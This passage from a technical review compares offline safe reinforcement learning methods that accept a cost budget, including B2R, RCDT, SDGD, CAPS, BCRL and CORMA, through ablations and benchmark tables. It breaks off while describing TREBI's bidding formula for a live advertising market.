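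Removing the filter also raised the cost considerably, particularly on CarCircle, HopperVelocity and MetaDrive's hard roads with light traffic, and made results vary more between training runs. Assuming the shift stayed in place, every recording then started with a label of 10, even those with a total cost of 40. The first label would have given no information about the cost to come, and requesting a high reward would have favoured the more dangerous drives.

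A B2R model trained for one budget receives the same label at the start of every episode, so the label can affect cost only later in the episode.

Replacing B2R's rotary position encoding with a standard absolute one raised the cost and lowered the reward on CarCircle, HopperVelocity and MetaDrive's easy roads with medium traffic. Part of B2R's advantage over CDT may therefore come from the rotary encoding, which is unrelated to budgets.

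The three alternatives to the constant shift had different weaknesses. Spreading the unused budget evenly over the episode did worse on CarCircle and on the easy roads with medium traffic. Su and colleagues suspect that it obscures when costs occur. Scaling the labels earned more reward on AntVelocity but led to more violations on HopperVelocity. Adding false costs at random steps worked surprisingly well on many tasks.

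Safe recordings also have to be plentiful. Su and colleagues retrained B2R on random subsets of the filtered data with a budget of 10, which gave these normalised costs:

| Task | 5% of safe data | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| MetaDrive, easy roads, light traffic | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| MetaDrive, medium roads, medium traffic | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

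With 5 per cent of the data, the ball-shaped robot incurred a cost of 25, although no trajectory in its training data cost more than 10. The car on the medium roads was safe with 5 per cent of the data but unsafe with 20 per cent. With 5 per cent, its reward was 0.35, less than half its reward with all the data, so its low cost may reflect poor driving more than caution.

### Weights, value estimates and a penalty in RCDT

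RCDT extends CDT with trajectory weights, a learned estimate of future reward and a cost penalty. Bai and colleagues tested versions that each leave out one of these additions, using swimming, hopping and walking robots that must obey a speed limit. The table shows means over the three tasks, with reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Additions to CDT | Mean reward | Mean normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
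| None | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Weights and reward estimate | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Reward estimate and penalty | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| All three (RCDT) | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Plain CDT has the lowest mean cost, at 0.18. The two additions other than the penalty raise it to 0.48, and the penalty then lowers it to 0.31. The penalty is therefore essential for reducing cost, as Bai and colleagues claim, only in a model that already has the other two additions. The full model earns more reward than plain CDT, mainly on the hopping robot, where the reward rises from 0.61 to 0.80.

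Removing the weights increases RCDT's cost more than removing the penalty does. The weights are a mild form of data selection, since they reduce the influence of high-cost drives without deleting them. On this small sample, selection therefore lowers cost at least as much as the explicit penalty does.

Every version in the table met the average budget on all three tasks, so the experiment cannot show which part prevents a violation. Repeating it on AntCircle or CarGoal2, where the full RCDT exceeds its budget, would reveal more. The table also has no version that removes the cost label or adds only the penalty to CDT.

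BC-Safe did worse than CDT here, with a mean cost of 0.59 and a mean reward of 0.55. On the swimming robot, its cost was 1.07, slightly over the budget, compared with 0.30 for CDT. This is some of the best evidence that conditioning on labels can achieve more than copying safe drives. But as in the earlier comparison, the return label and the transformer could be responsible for the improvement.

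### Changing RCDT's training data

Bai and colleagues also trained CDT and RCDT on altered datasets for five speed-limited robots. In one series, they deleted the recordings with the highest rewards. In another, they kept only the two extremes, such as the top 10 and bottom 10 per cent by reward, which left a very uneven mixture. These are the means over the five robots:

| Recordings kept | CDT reward | CDT cost | RCDT reward | RCDT cost |
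|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Bottom 80% | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Bottom 70% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Bottom 60% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Top and bottom 30% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Top and bottom 20% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Top and bottom 10% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Removing the 40 per cent of recordings with the highest reward more than quadrupled CDT's mean cost. This is surprising because faster robots earn more reward and are more likely to break the speed limit, so the remaining recordings should be safer. A possible explanation is that the requested reward stayed the same while the recordings that could match it were gone. Coverage theory predicts that such requests become unreliable. RCDT's cost also rose but stayed below CDT's.

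RCDT's results were less favourable on the uneven mixtures. With only the top and bottom 10 per cent, its mean cost was twice that of CDT, although it also earned more reward. RCDT still met the average budget in all 30 combinations of robot and altered dataset. CDT exceeded it in two, with a cost of 1.64 for the two-legged runner on the bottom 60 per cent and 1.50 for the hopping robot on the top and bottom 20 per cent. CDT's cost for the hopping robot fell to 0.27 when the researchers removed more data, so differences between single entries are partly due to chance.

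Changing only the data in these tests moved CDT's mean cost between 0.15 and 0.69, while the architecture and the kind of labels stayed the same.

### Removing or swapping SDGD's guidance

SDGD conditions its diffusion model on the cost budget and uses a gradient to guide it toward higher reward. In ablations by Chen and colleagues, the planner earned less reward without the gradient and violated the cost limit without the budget condition.

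The second result is direct evidence that the budget input limits SDGD's cost, since the planner still used the reward gradient and had learned from the same recordings. But without the budget input, the planner imitates both safe and unsafe drives, so the input acts like a filter applied during sampling instead of before training. A diffusion model trained only on drives within a budget of 10 might therefore do just as well at that budget without any budget input.

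Swapping the two kinds of guidance, so that a gradient handled cost and the condition handled reward, led to violations on all five tasks tested.

| Task | SDGD cost | Swapped cost | SDGD reward | Swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 9.38 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Car-Run | 0.03 | 3.84 | 0.97 | 2.18 |
| CarButton1 | 0.63 | 2.01 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.34 | 1.92 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
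| CarButton2 | 0.62 | 1.11 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The swapped version still used cost information, so its failure resembles that of the Decision Transformer with only a cost label. On Car-Run, its reward was more than twice the highest in the data, which again suggests that it left the range of recorded driving. For the hopping robot, the swap lowered reward and increased violations, so it did not simply trade safety for reward.

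Chen and colleagues blame the violations on unreliable cost predictions. The weak correlation they found between predicted and true cost makes this plausible, but correlation is an incomplete measure of a predictor used to enforce a limit. Predictions that are always 3 units too low correlate perfectly with true cost, yet a planner using them would accept a plan with a true cost of 12 under a budget of 10. A more direct test would give the same planner a more accurate predictor and check whether the violations stop.

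SDGD also depends on its relabelled rewards. Without them, stronger reward guidance increased reward but broke the cost limit, whereas the planner stayed within the limit when they were used. Penalising costs over a longer opening stretch made the planner even more cautious. CDT's cost also exceeds the budget at high reward requests if the relabelled copies are missing. Both models need relabelled training data as well as a budget input to keep cost within the limit when they are steered towards high reward.

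### Separating the data from the budget

Two experiments by Liu and colleagues on Ant-Run and Drone-Run come closest to a clean comparison. One is their filtering test with an ordinary Decision Transformer, and the other added a cost label without filtering. Together, they cover three of the four combinations of filtering and cost labels.

| Training data | Cost label | Ant-Run reward | Ant-Run cost | Drone-Run reward | Drone-Run cost |
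|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 96.13 | 2.47 | 49.09 | 4.69 |
| All | Yes | 91.69 | 1.32 | 72.30 | 4.43 |
| Filtered | No | 81.26 | 0.91 | 63.88 | 1.03 |
| Filtered | Yes | – | – | – | – |

The cost label reduced the normalised cost by 1.15 on Ant-Run and by only 0.26 on Drone-Run. Filtering reduced it by 1.56 on Ant-Run and 3.66 on Drone-Run. The same filter also lowered the mean cost on the two tasks for two offline algorithms that ignore cost, from 4.20 to 0.85 for BCQ and from 1.08 to 0.28 for BEAR. So when a single budget is known in advance, most of the compliance on these tasks can come from the choice of data.

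Filtering may reduce reward less than BC-Safe's results suggest. On Drone-Run, the filtered Decision Transformer earned as much reward as CDT without receiving a budget, but its cost slightly exceeded the limit. On Ant-Run, it earned about 8 points less than CDT at a similar cost. The comparison is imperfect because adding the cost label also raised the Drone-Run reward from 49 to 72, and the models may have received different reward requests.

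Selecting the training data can keep cost low overall, but it cannot explain why a trained model's cost changes when the user changes the budget. A policy that is trained on drives with costs up to 40 and does not receive the budget as input behaves the same whether the user allows 10 or 40. CDT's training data stayed the same in the tests that varied the budget, so the change in its cost must have come from the budget input.

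The missing experiment would train the same transformer on all four combinations in the table, with the same reward requests, and run each model at several budgets. The filter would have to stay fixed at the largest of these budgets, since changing it for each budget would change the data along with the request. Another test, which needs no retraining, would run a trained model with its cost label frozen at the starting value instead of falling as costs accumulate. If the realised cost stayed the same, the model would not be using the remaining budget.

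The B2R model for several budgets also needs a control trained without cost labels, because its merged dataset contains more copies of low-cost drives than of high-cost ones, and this alone would tend to make a model cautious. For example, if the unlabelled version had a cost of 12 on BallCircle, it would meet budgets of 20 and 40 without being given either, and only the result at a budget of 10 would depend on the label.

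## Comparisons with other policies that accept a budget

CAPS, CCAC, C2IQL and BCRL can also accept a new budget, using learned values, the estimates of future reward and cost that RCDT also uses. They do not learn from labelled trajectories, as transformers do, or generate new ones, as diffusion planners do. Each method chooses one action at a time and uses one trained model for every budget.

### Switching between a fast driver and a cautious one

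Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS) has the simplest rule. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximise reward regardless of cost and another to minimise cost regardless of reward. Training also produces two value functions. Q_r(s, a) estimates the future reward after action a in state s. Q_c(s, a) estimates the future cost if the car takes action a and then drives as cautiously as it can. Each time step goes as follows:

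1. The program computes the action that each policy would take.
2. It discards an action if Q_c plus the cost incurred so far exceeds κ.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest Q_r.
4. If no action remains, it takes the one with the lowest Q_c.

Suppose κ = 10 and the car has already incurred a cost of 4. The fast policy would overtake, with Q_c = 7, and the cautious one would stay behind, with Q_c = 2. Overtaking would bring the expected total cost to 11, which is over the budget, so the car stays behind. With κ = 20, both actions are within the budget, and the car overtakes because its expected reward is higher if it does.

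CAPS uses the budget only in step 2, so it needs no budgets in training, and the user can change κ at any time. Chemingui and colleagues also tried four and eight policies with intermediate trade-offs, but these did little better than two.

CAPS can respond to the budget only by switching between the policies it has. On CarGoal1, where a car-like robot drives to a goal among hazards, the cautious policy alone incurred a cost of about 15, so CAPS had little chance of meeting a budget of 10. Its cost was 15.1 when Chen and colleagues tested it at that budget. At the usual budgets of 20, 40 and 80, its score of 0.38 is what a constant cost of 13 would produce, so CAPS may hardly respond to the budget on this task. Part of the cause is that the two policies share most of one network, which raised the cautious policy's reward from about 0.30 to 0.36 but also raised its cost from about 10 to 15.

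With exact cost estimates, Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected cost of an episode of T steps is at most

$$\max\{V_c(s_0),\,\kappa\} + T\varepsilon .$$

V_c(s₀) is the lowest expected cost from the starting state. The number ε is the largest difference in lowest future cost between two states that the same action can lead to. It is zero if every action has a fixed result. CAPS subtracts observed costs from the budget, so it has the weakness shown by the example of the clear and busy roads, and ε measures how much harm that weakness can do. Even ε = 0.1 permits an excess of 20 over 200 steps. Chemingui and colleagues expect ε to be small in most of the benchmark tasks.

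Chemingui and colleagues also tried a different cost estimate, which assumes that each policy stays in control until the end of the episode. CAPS then became far too cautious and earned much less reward. They suspect estimation errors, but even exact estimates would have made CAPS more cautious, because taking one risky action and then acting carefully incurs less cost than taking risks until the episode ends. Replacing only the reward estimate did little harm, since only cost estimates are compared with a fixed limit.

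### Giving the budget to the policy

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents CCAC, a method with a single policy, π(a | s, κ), that takes both the state and the budget as inputs. At run time, the program draws an action from this policy. The value functions also receive the budget during training, so overtaking can have a high value at κ = 40 and a low one at κ = 5. CCAC first trains a generative model of the data for different budgets, which Brahmanage and Kumar criticise for needing a lot of computation. Guo and colleagues designed the method to handle states and actions missing from the data, since these can lead to violations or excessive caution. Unlike CAPS, CCAC does not compare an estimated cost with κ before acting, so its response to a budget depends entirely on what its networks have learned.

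*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) also conditions learned values on the budget. At run time, the user supplies a limit and the method acts on the values learned for that limit. Its distinctive feature is a network that converts discounted costs into undiscounted totals. Value learning usually discounts future costs, but most users set a budget for the undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 counts as 10 if it occurs now and as about 3.7 if it occurs in 100 steps. No fixed factor converts both correctly, so C2IQL learns the conversion from data. Liu, Li and Zhang report higher rewards than their baselines on DSRL, with costs within several limits. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Brahmanage and Kumar include C2IQL in their comparisons.

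### Training on affordable actions

BCRL permits an action only if its lowest expected future cost, Q_c, fits the remaining budget. The version for recorded data applies this rule to the training examples. For every recorded step, Brahmanage and Kumar estimate Q_c and draw a random budget between Q_c and the highest possible cost. They then train a policy to imitate the recorded action given the state and this budget, with more weight on actions that bring more reward. If overtaking has a Q_c of 6 and braking has a Q_c of 1, overtaking appears in training only with budgets of 6 or more, so the trained policy should brake at a budget of 3.

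If B2R would discard a drive, BCRL can still use its harmless first half, provided other drivers continued safely from the same place.

At run time, the policy receives the budget

$$\delta_t = \frac{\kappa - C_t}{H-t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma},$$

where C_t is the cost so far and H is the maximum length of the episode. The first fraction spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps, and the second converts it into a discounted total. With κ = 10, H = 200 and γ = 0.99, the input starts at about 4.3. If the first 100 steps bring no cost, it rises to about 6.3. As with CDT, the input turns negative once the car exceeds its budget.

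Unlike the procedure in BCRL's theorem, this one does not check Q_c before acting, and it subtracts observed costs without the correction for luck. The proof therefore does not cover the controller that Brahmanage and Kumar tested. In practice, the correction made little difference to safety. They trained one version with it and one without, and both stayed within the average budget on all 38 DSRL tasks.

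### Results against CDT and the diffusion planners

The table shows how many tasks each method kept within its budget. The last row comes from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, who also developed CAPS. The paper's main comparison uses the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks.

| Paper | Budgets | CAPS | CCAC | CDT | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
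| CAPS | usual three | 34 of 38 | – | 19 of 38 | – |
| CAPS | 10 for SafetyGymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 18 of 38 | – | 11 of 38 | – |
| BCRL | usual three | 34 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 21 of 38 | BCRL 38 |
| SDGD | 10 | 21 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 | SDGD 36, TREBI 15 |
| Online Optimization | 5 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | FISOR 6 |

CAPS stays within the budget more often than CDT in every row. Chemingui and colleagues compared the two at six budget levels without retraining either. At the loosest level, 80 for SafetyGymnasium and 40 elsewhere, CAPS met 33 budgets and CDT met 25. The counts show that a model can meet many different budgets without a transformer or a planner, although a policy with a constant cost would also meet more budgets as the limit rose.

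SDGD's result is the best argument for generating whole trajectories. At a budget of 10, SDGD was safe on 15 more tasks than CAPS, with almost the same mean reward (0.33 against CAPS's 0.35). Chen and colleagues argue that acting step by step lets small errors build up, but they tested this by measuring errors in predicted trajectories, and CAPS observes the real state and cost at every step. Some of CAPS's failures are more likely due to a cautious policy whose cost exceeds 10, as on CarGoal1.

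BCRL is safe on 38 tasks when its cost is averaged over the usual budgets. No published test compares it with SDGD. Brahmanage and Kumar also publish the spread of their results, which shows that some of these averages include violations. On PointButton1, where a simple robot presses buttons, the mean cost is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 2.10. The standard deviation would be at most 0.41 if every result were within the limit of 1.

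BCRL has a lower mean cost than the newer transformers, B2R and RCDT, but also a lower mean reward, so it is not clearly better. On the 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks that the B2R and RCDT papers share, BCRL's mean reward is 0.47 and its mean cost is 0.57, compared with about 0.5 and 0.71 for B2R and 0.59 and 0.95 for RCDT. These scores come from three separate papers, and the B2R results use a separately trained model for each budget.

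### Where the papers disagree

CAPS gives similar results when different groups run it. Brahmanage and Kumar reran it with its developers' code, and it failed on the same four tasks as in the original paper (CarCircle1, CarCircle2, SwimmerVelocity and DroneRun). In the SDGD paper, CAPS was safe on 21 tasks with a budget of 10 on every task. This is consistent with the original results, where CAPS met 18 budgets at a tighter setting and 28 at a looser one. But on DroneRun, the SDGD paper reports a normalised cost of 13.57 for CAPS at a budget of 10, while the original average of 2.19 over three budgets implies at most 6.57 at that budget.

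The results for CDT vary more. Chemingui and colleagues reran it and counted 19 safe tasks, though only 18 of the costs they list are at or below 1. The BCRL paper reprints older scores, with 21 safe tasks. CDT's mean cost over all 38 tasks is 1.31 in the rerun and 0.99 in the older results. The SDGD paper reports a cost of about 129 for CDT on CarButton2 at a budget of 10. This looked suspicious because the older scores implied a cost of at most 54, but it is more plausible given the rerun's score of 3.53, which implies at most 121. For budgets outside the usual set, Chemingui and colleagues had to estimate reward requests, because CDT's developers had set them by hand for each task without explaining how. Poor requests could account for some of CDT's failures at those budgets.

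Guo and colleagues report that CCAC significantly outperforms existing methods on DSRL, but the later papers do not support this. In both the BCRL and SDGD papers, CCAC's safe tasks include the nine MetaDrive tasks, where its reward is slightly below zero, meaning its cars earned less reward than the worst drive in the data. On Car-Run, its average normalised cost of 0.68 in the BCRL paper implies a cost of at most 2.04 at a budget of 10, but Chen and colleagues report 18.13 at that budget. Unstable training may explain the difference. Chemingui and colleagues found a mean of 24.57 on this task at a budget of 5, with a standard deviation of 20.94 over three training runs.

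### Cost estimates or matching recordings

The BCRL paper tests CDT and three value-based methods at the same budgets, and the best method depends on the task. Each cell below gives the mean reward followed by the mean normalised cost.

| Tasks | CDT | CAPS | CCAC | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four button-pressing tasks | 0.33, 1.61 | 0.02, 0.60 | 0.57, 7.57 | −0.02, 0.55 |
| CarCircle1 and CarCircle2 | 0.63, 2.13 | 0.53, 1.55 | 0.52, 3.94 | 0.49, 0.46 |
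| Five speed-limited robots | 0.81, 0.41 | 0.71, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.62 | 0.77, 0.58 |
| Nine MetaDrive tasks | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.38, 0.54 | −0.06, 0.07 | 0.69, 0.81 |

The strongest evidence for estimating costs comes from the circle tasks, where BCRL earned about as much reward as B2R while incurring less than a quarter of the cost, although both learned from the same benchmark data. A value-based method can stitch partial trajectories together, which helps when the data contain few of the complete, matching trajectories that a transformer needs.

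On the speed-limited robots, CDT earned more reward and incurred less cost than the three value-based methods. In the rerun by Chemingui and colleagues, it also beat CAPS on both measures. CDT's cost labels are sums of recorded costs, so they contain no estimation error. They work well when the data include many suitable trajectories, but Su and colleagues find such labels least reliable when the cost lies outside the range of the data.

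No method solves the button tasks. CAPS and BCRL count as safe on all four, but their robots achieve almost nothing.

Cost estimates are least reliable for actions that the recorded drivers seldom took. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute errors in estimated cost to the difference between the learned policy's behaviour and the data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same problem for learned values in general. The problem can affect CAPS at run time, because its policies can propose actions that no driver in the data took. If Q_c is too low for such an action, the action passes the check.

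Brahmanage and Kumar measured how much BCRL depends on its cost estimates by stopping the training of those estimates early. With 20 per cent of the training, the normalised cost was 2.79 on CarCircle1 and 2.49 on CarCircle2, compared with about 0.5 after full training. They call the effect minor, which is true of the two navigation tasks they tested but not of the CarCircle tasks. BCRL depends most on accurate estimates in the CarCircle tasks, which are also where it most clearly beats the transformers.

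BCRL, C2IQL and the safer version of CAPS all build on implicit Q-learning, which avoids guesses about unrecorded actions by evaluating only recorded ones during training. To estimate the lowest cost available in a state, BCRL fits a number V to the estimated costs of the actions taken there. Costs below V get a weight of 1 − τ, and costs above V get a weight of τ. If half the actions cost 2 and half cost 10, τ = 0.5 gives the plain average of 6, while τ = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. The true minimum is 2, so V is a cautious overestimate, and it becomes more cautious as τ rises.

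This setting strongly affects safety. When Brahmanage and Kumar raised τ from 0.2 to 0.4 on eight tasks, the realised cost fell steadily on six of them, as expected from the arithmetic. On BallRun, the cost rose from 0.07 to 3.79. It also rose to 3.30 when they changed the corresponding reward setting from 0.5 to 0.6, although this change does not affect the cost estimates. They used a search to guide their choice of both settings separately for each suite, so the count of 38 safe tasks partly reflects this tuning. An engineer without a simulator could not tune BCRL in this way. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for CDT on all their tasks, although they set its reward requests by hand.

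Before a controller runs, poor coverage is also easier to detect than an error in the estimated cost of an action that no driver took. An engineer can count how many recorded drives have both a cost near the budget and a reward near the requested one. The recordings can't reveal the error in the estimate because they don't include that action.

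## Tests with new dynamics, several constraints and real data

Almost all the scores so far come from policies tested in the simulator that generated their training data, under a single cost limit. In real use, a delivery robot may move to a busier warehouse, and a drone may have to stay inside a safe area while keeping its speed between two limits. A few studies test models under conditions like these. Two others use real data from an online advertising market and a busy shipping lane.

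### From an easy task to a harder one

*Safe-CDT*, a method from 2026, transfers CDT from CarGoal1 to CarGoal2, where the same car-like robot must reach its goal among more obstacles. Fixed labels become unreliable after such a transfer, because a reward that was achievable at a cost of 30 on the easier task may not be achievable at that cost on the harder one.

The method therefore adjusts the reward and cost targets according to how achievable they appear to be. It estimates this with the Wilson score, a standard way of judging a success rate from few attempts. If k of n attempts succeed and p = k/n, the lower end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

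$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

Eight successes in ten attempts give 0.49, while 80 in 100 give 0.71. The success rate is the same, but a cautious scheduler would rely more on the second target. If the attempts must be made in the new surroundings, some may exceed the limit. Calibrating a budget with test drives has the same drawback.

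Safe-CDT also fine-tunes the network with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 128 × 128 weight matrix W, LoRA might learn a 128 × 4 matrix B and a 4 × 128 matrix A and then use W + BA, which means training 1,024 numbers instead of 16,384. Safe-CDT therefore still needs some light training to adapt to a new task. The user can still change the cost label after fine-tuning.

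With a budget of 30 on CarGoal2, Safe-CDT had a mean cost of 8.56, a normalised cost of about 0.29. Its violation rate was the lowest of the methods compared on this pair of tasks. As a rough comparison, CDT trained on CarGoal2's own recordings has a normalised cost of 1.25, averaged over budgets of 20, 40 and 80, in the scores that Brahmanage and Kumar reprint. But Safe-CDT's low cost is a success only if the robot still reaches its goals. On other pairs of tasks, Safe-CDT's safety varied with the environment.

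A sweep of 150 runs with different targets suggests that the cost label can also be used to trade cost against reward in the new surroundings. But the robot has the same dynamics in both tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well this would work with worn brakes or on a wet road.

### A prompt instead of new training

Han, Kim and Lee, in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, leave the network's parameters unchanged at test time. They place a short imagined trajectory in front of the real observations, much as a user of a language model might put a worked example in a prompt. The program chooses it in two rounds:

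1. The transformer generates several trajectories from the robot's starting state. For each step, the program computes the energy −log ρ(s, a), where ρ(s, a) is the estimated frequency with which the policy visits state s and takes action a. Unfamiliar steps have high energy.
2. The program picks the trajectory whose highest energy is lowest and cuts out a few steps leading up to that peak.
3. The transformer generates further trajectories that continue from this stretch.
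4. The program keeps the one that most consistently moves towards familiar states, and takes the prompt from it.

The fourth step uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady decrease shows that a system is settling into a stable region. Five trajectories in the first round worked about as well as 100.

The method equates safe behaviour with familiar behaviour. This is reasonable for a robot that might otherwise stray outside its data, but if the recorded robots often drove through a hazard, the method would treat driving through it as safe. It also does not use the requested budget to choose the prompt.

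The method needs no retraining at test time, as claimed. However, the transformer has to predict future states to simulate a trajectory, so Han and colleagues add a decoder that predicts them. An existing CDT that outputs only actions would need this decoder trained first.

| Model and tasks | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, 12 SafetyGymnasium tasks | 0.374 | 1.242 |
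| The same with a random prompt | 0.392 | 1.125 |
| The same with a selected prompt | 0.401 | 1.033 |
| CDT, the same 12 tasks | 0.389 | 1.18 |
| CDT with a selected prompt | 0.392 | 0.895 |
| CDT, eight BulletSafetyGym tasks | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| CDT with a selected prompt | 0.34 | 0.37 |

A random prompt achieved more than half of the Decision Transformer's cost reduction, so having any prompt accounts for much of the benefit. With the selected prompt, the model met the average budget on five of the 12 tasks instead of four, but its cost on PointButton1 rose from 1.19 to 1.38.

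CDT's improvement looks larger, but its scores without a prompt may come from a different training run. Its average costs without a prompt, 1.18 and 1.04, equal the averages of the older benchmark scores for the same tasks, so Han and colleagues probably reprinted the older scores. On BulletSafetyGym, the prompt also halved the reward. Because the robots ran on the tasks that supplied their data, these scores measure the effect of prompting more than adaptation to new dynamics.

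### Two or three limits at once

A model can take several budgets if it receives a cost-to-go label for each. *CORMA* tests this with a multi-constraint version of CDT and finds two problems. More labels make the input longer, and the reward request becomes harder to choose, because a reward that suits the collision budget may be too high for the speed budget.

CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. Mamba processes a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. With a window of 50 steps, going from one cost label to three lengthens the input from 200 tokens to 300, which multiplies the transformer's comparisons by about 2.25. Mamba's computation grows only in proportion to the length. CORMA takes 0.005 seconds per decision, compared with 0.008 for CDT.

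The user gives CORMA only the budgets, and the model sets the reward request itself. A separate small network, called an expert, handles each constraint. Its input includes the recent trajectory with the cost label for that constraint alone, and its output is a bell curve over possible returns-to-go with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². Another network, the router, looks at the current state and the remaining fraction of each budget and gives the experts weights α_i that add up to 1. Multiplying the weighted curves gives a new bell curve with

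$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

CORMA draws the return-to-go from this curve and passes it and all the cost labels to the part of the network that chooses the action.

Suppose the collision expert predicts a return-to-go of 60 with a variance of 25, and the speed expert predicts 40 with a variance of 100. With equal weights, the combined mean is 56, because the collision expert's prediction has lower variance. If the router gives the speed expert a weight of 0.8, the mean falls to 50. Both requested returns are higher than the speed expert's prediction because the formula takes a weighted average rather than the value for the tightest constraint.

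Training has three stages, starting with the action network, which uses the same kind of loss as CDT. Each expert then takes the half of the recordings with the lowest cost for its constraint and trains on the fifth of that half with the highest reward. Finally, the router learns weights that make the recorded returns-to-go probable, while the other parts stay fixed. Its loss contains no cost term, so it learns to keep costs within a budget only indirectly, through the choice of recordings. On four tasks, training all the parts together instead of in stages raised the cost from 0.94 to 2.48.

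### What CORMA's new budgets test

The tests use circle, goal, push and button tasks with one limit on collisions or leaving the safe area and another on high speed. The harder versions add a limit on low speed, so a robot that stands still incurs a cost and can no longer score well that way. The score is the highest normalised cost, so exceeding any one budget pushes it above 1.

| Test | CDT cost | CDT within all budgets | CORMA cost | CORMA within all budgets |
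|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1.37 | 1 of 10 | 0.94 | 10 of 10 |
| Budget combinations in the data | 1.29 | 5 of 30 | 0.96 | 26 of 30 |
| New budget combinations | 1.85 | 0 of 9 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 |
| No recording within all budgets | 1.52 | 1 of 12 | 0.97 | 12 of 12 |

Each score in the main comparison is an average over five training runs with 20 episodes each. The extra safety did not lower reward in this comparison, where CORMA's mean reward was 85 and CDT's was 77 on a scale from 0 to 100.

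CORMA outperforms policies with learned values only when there is a third constraint. In the second test, CORMA, CAPS and CCAC each met all 15 combinations with two constraints. With three constraints, CORMA met 11 of 15, CAPS met four and CCAC met five.

The new budgets in the third row were close to the old ones, which weakens what looks like the strongest evidence for zero-shot budget changes. The researchers measured the distance as the root mean square of the relative changes and kept it to at most 5 per cent. For example, budgets of 10, 20 and 40 could become 9.5, 19 and 38. If only one of three budgets changed, it could move by up to 8.7 per cent. A policy with a normalised cost of 0.94 that ignored a 5 per cent cut in every budget would score 0.94/0.95 ≈ 0.99 and still count as safe. The test therefore can't establish that CORMA responded to the new budgets.

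In one experiment, the researchers made larger changes to the budgets, of up to 15 per cent, on the three-constraint circle task for a drone. All three costs stayed within the new budgets. If a policy with a score of 0.95 ignored a cut of that size, its score would rise to 1.12, so this result is better evidence that the policy responds to its budgets. But the new combinations included looser budgets too, so an average could hide a violation. A change of 15 per cent is also small compared with the doubling from 10 to 20 in the usual benchmark budgets.

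CDT's failure on the new combinations is harder to explain. On the eight tasks that also appear in the main comparison, its mean cost rose by 31 per cent, from 1.44 to 1.89. Such small changes in budget could raise the normalised cost of a policy that ignores the budget by at most about 10 per cent. CDT's mean reward also rose, from 78 to 85. A higher requested reward would produce both changes. Someone has to choose that request for CDT, so the comparison may partly measure how well the researchers chose it. CORMA avoids this problem by predicting the reward to request.

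The last row of the table reports a test of stitching. The researchers deleted every recording that met all the target budgets, so the models had no complete example to copy. CORMA stayed within budget on all 12 tasks with the same mean reward as CDT, 80.2. Models trained on whole trajectories share a weakness at stitching, so this test is demanding, and CORMA's results on it are more informative than its results on slightly altered budgets.

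Both the routing and Mamba help keep costs down. On the new budget combinations, a version that kept the routing but used a transformer to choose actions had a mean cost of 1.20, and Mamba without the routing had 1.48. The transformer also handled long histories badly. Without the experts, its mean cost on three tasks was lowest with a 30-step window, at 1.15, and rose to 2.24 with a 60-step window. Mamba's stayed below 1 with windows of 40 steps or more.

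### TREBI in a live advertising market

Lin and colleagues ran their diffusion planner, TREBI, on a real advertising platform for ten days. Each advertiser sets a maximum payment for the day and a target return on investment, the revenue it wants for each unit it pays. The system then bids for advertising slots on the advertiser's behalf. Its action is a multiplier k between 0.5 and 1.5 in the formula

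$$\text{bid}=k\cdot\frac{\text{click rate}\times\text{purchase rate}\times\text{sales value}}{\text{target return}},$$

where the three quantities on top are predictions. If 2 per cent of viewers click, 5 per cent of those buy and a sale brings in 300, the expected revenue is 0.30. With a target return of 3 and k = 1, the bid is 0.10. A k of 1.5 would win more slots but lower the expected return to 2.

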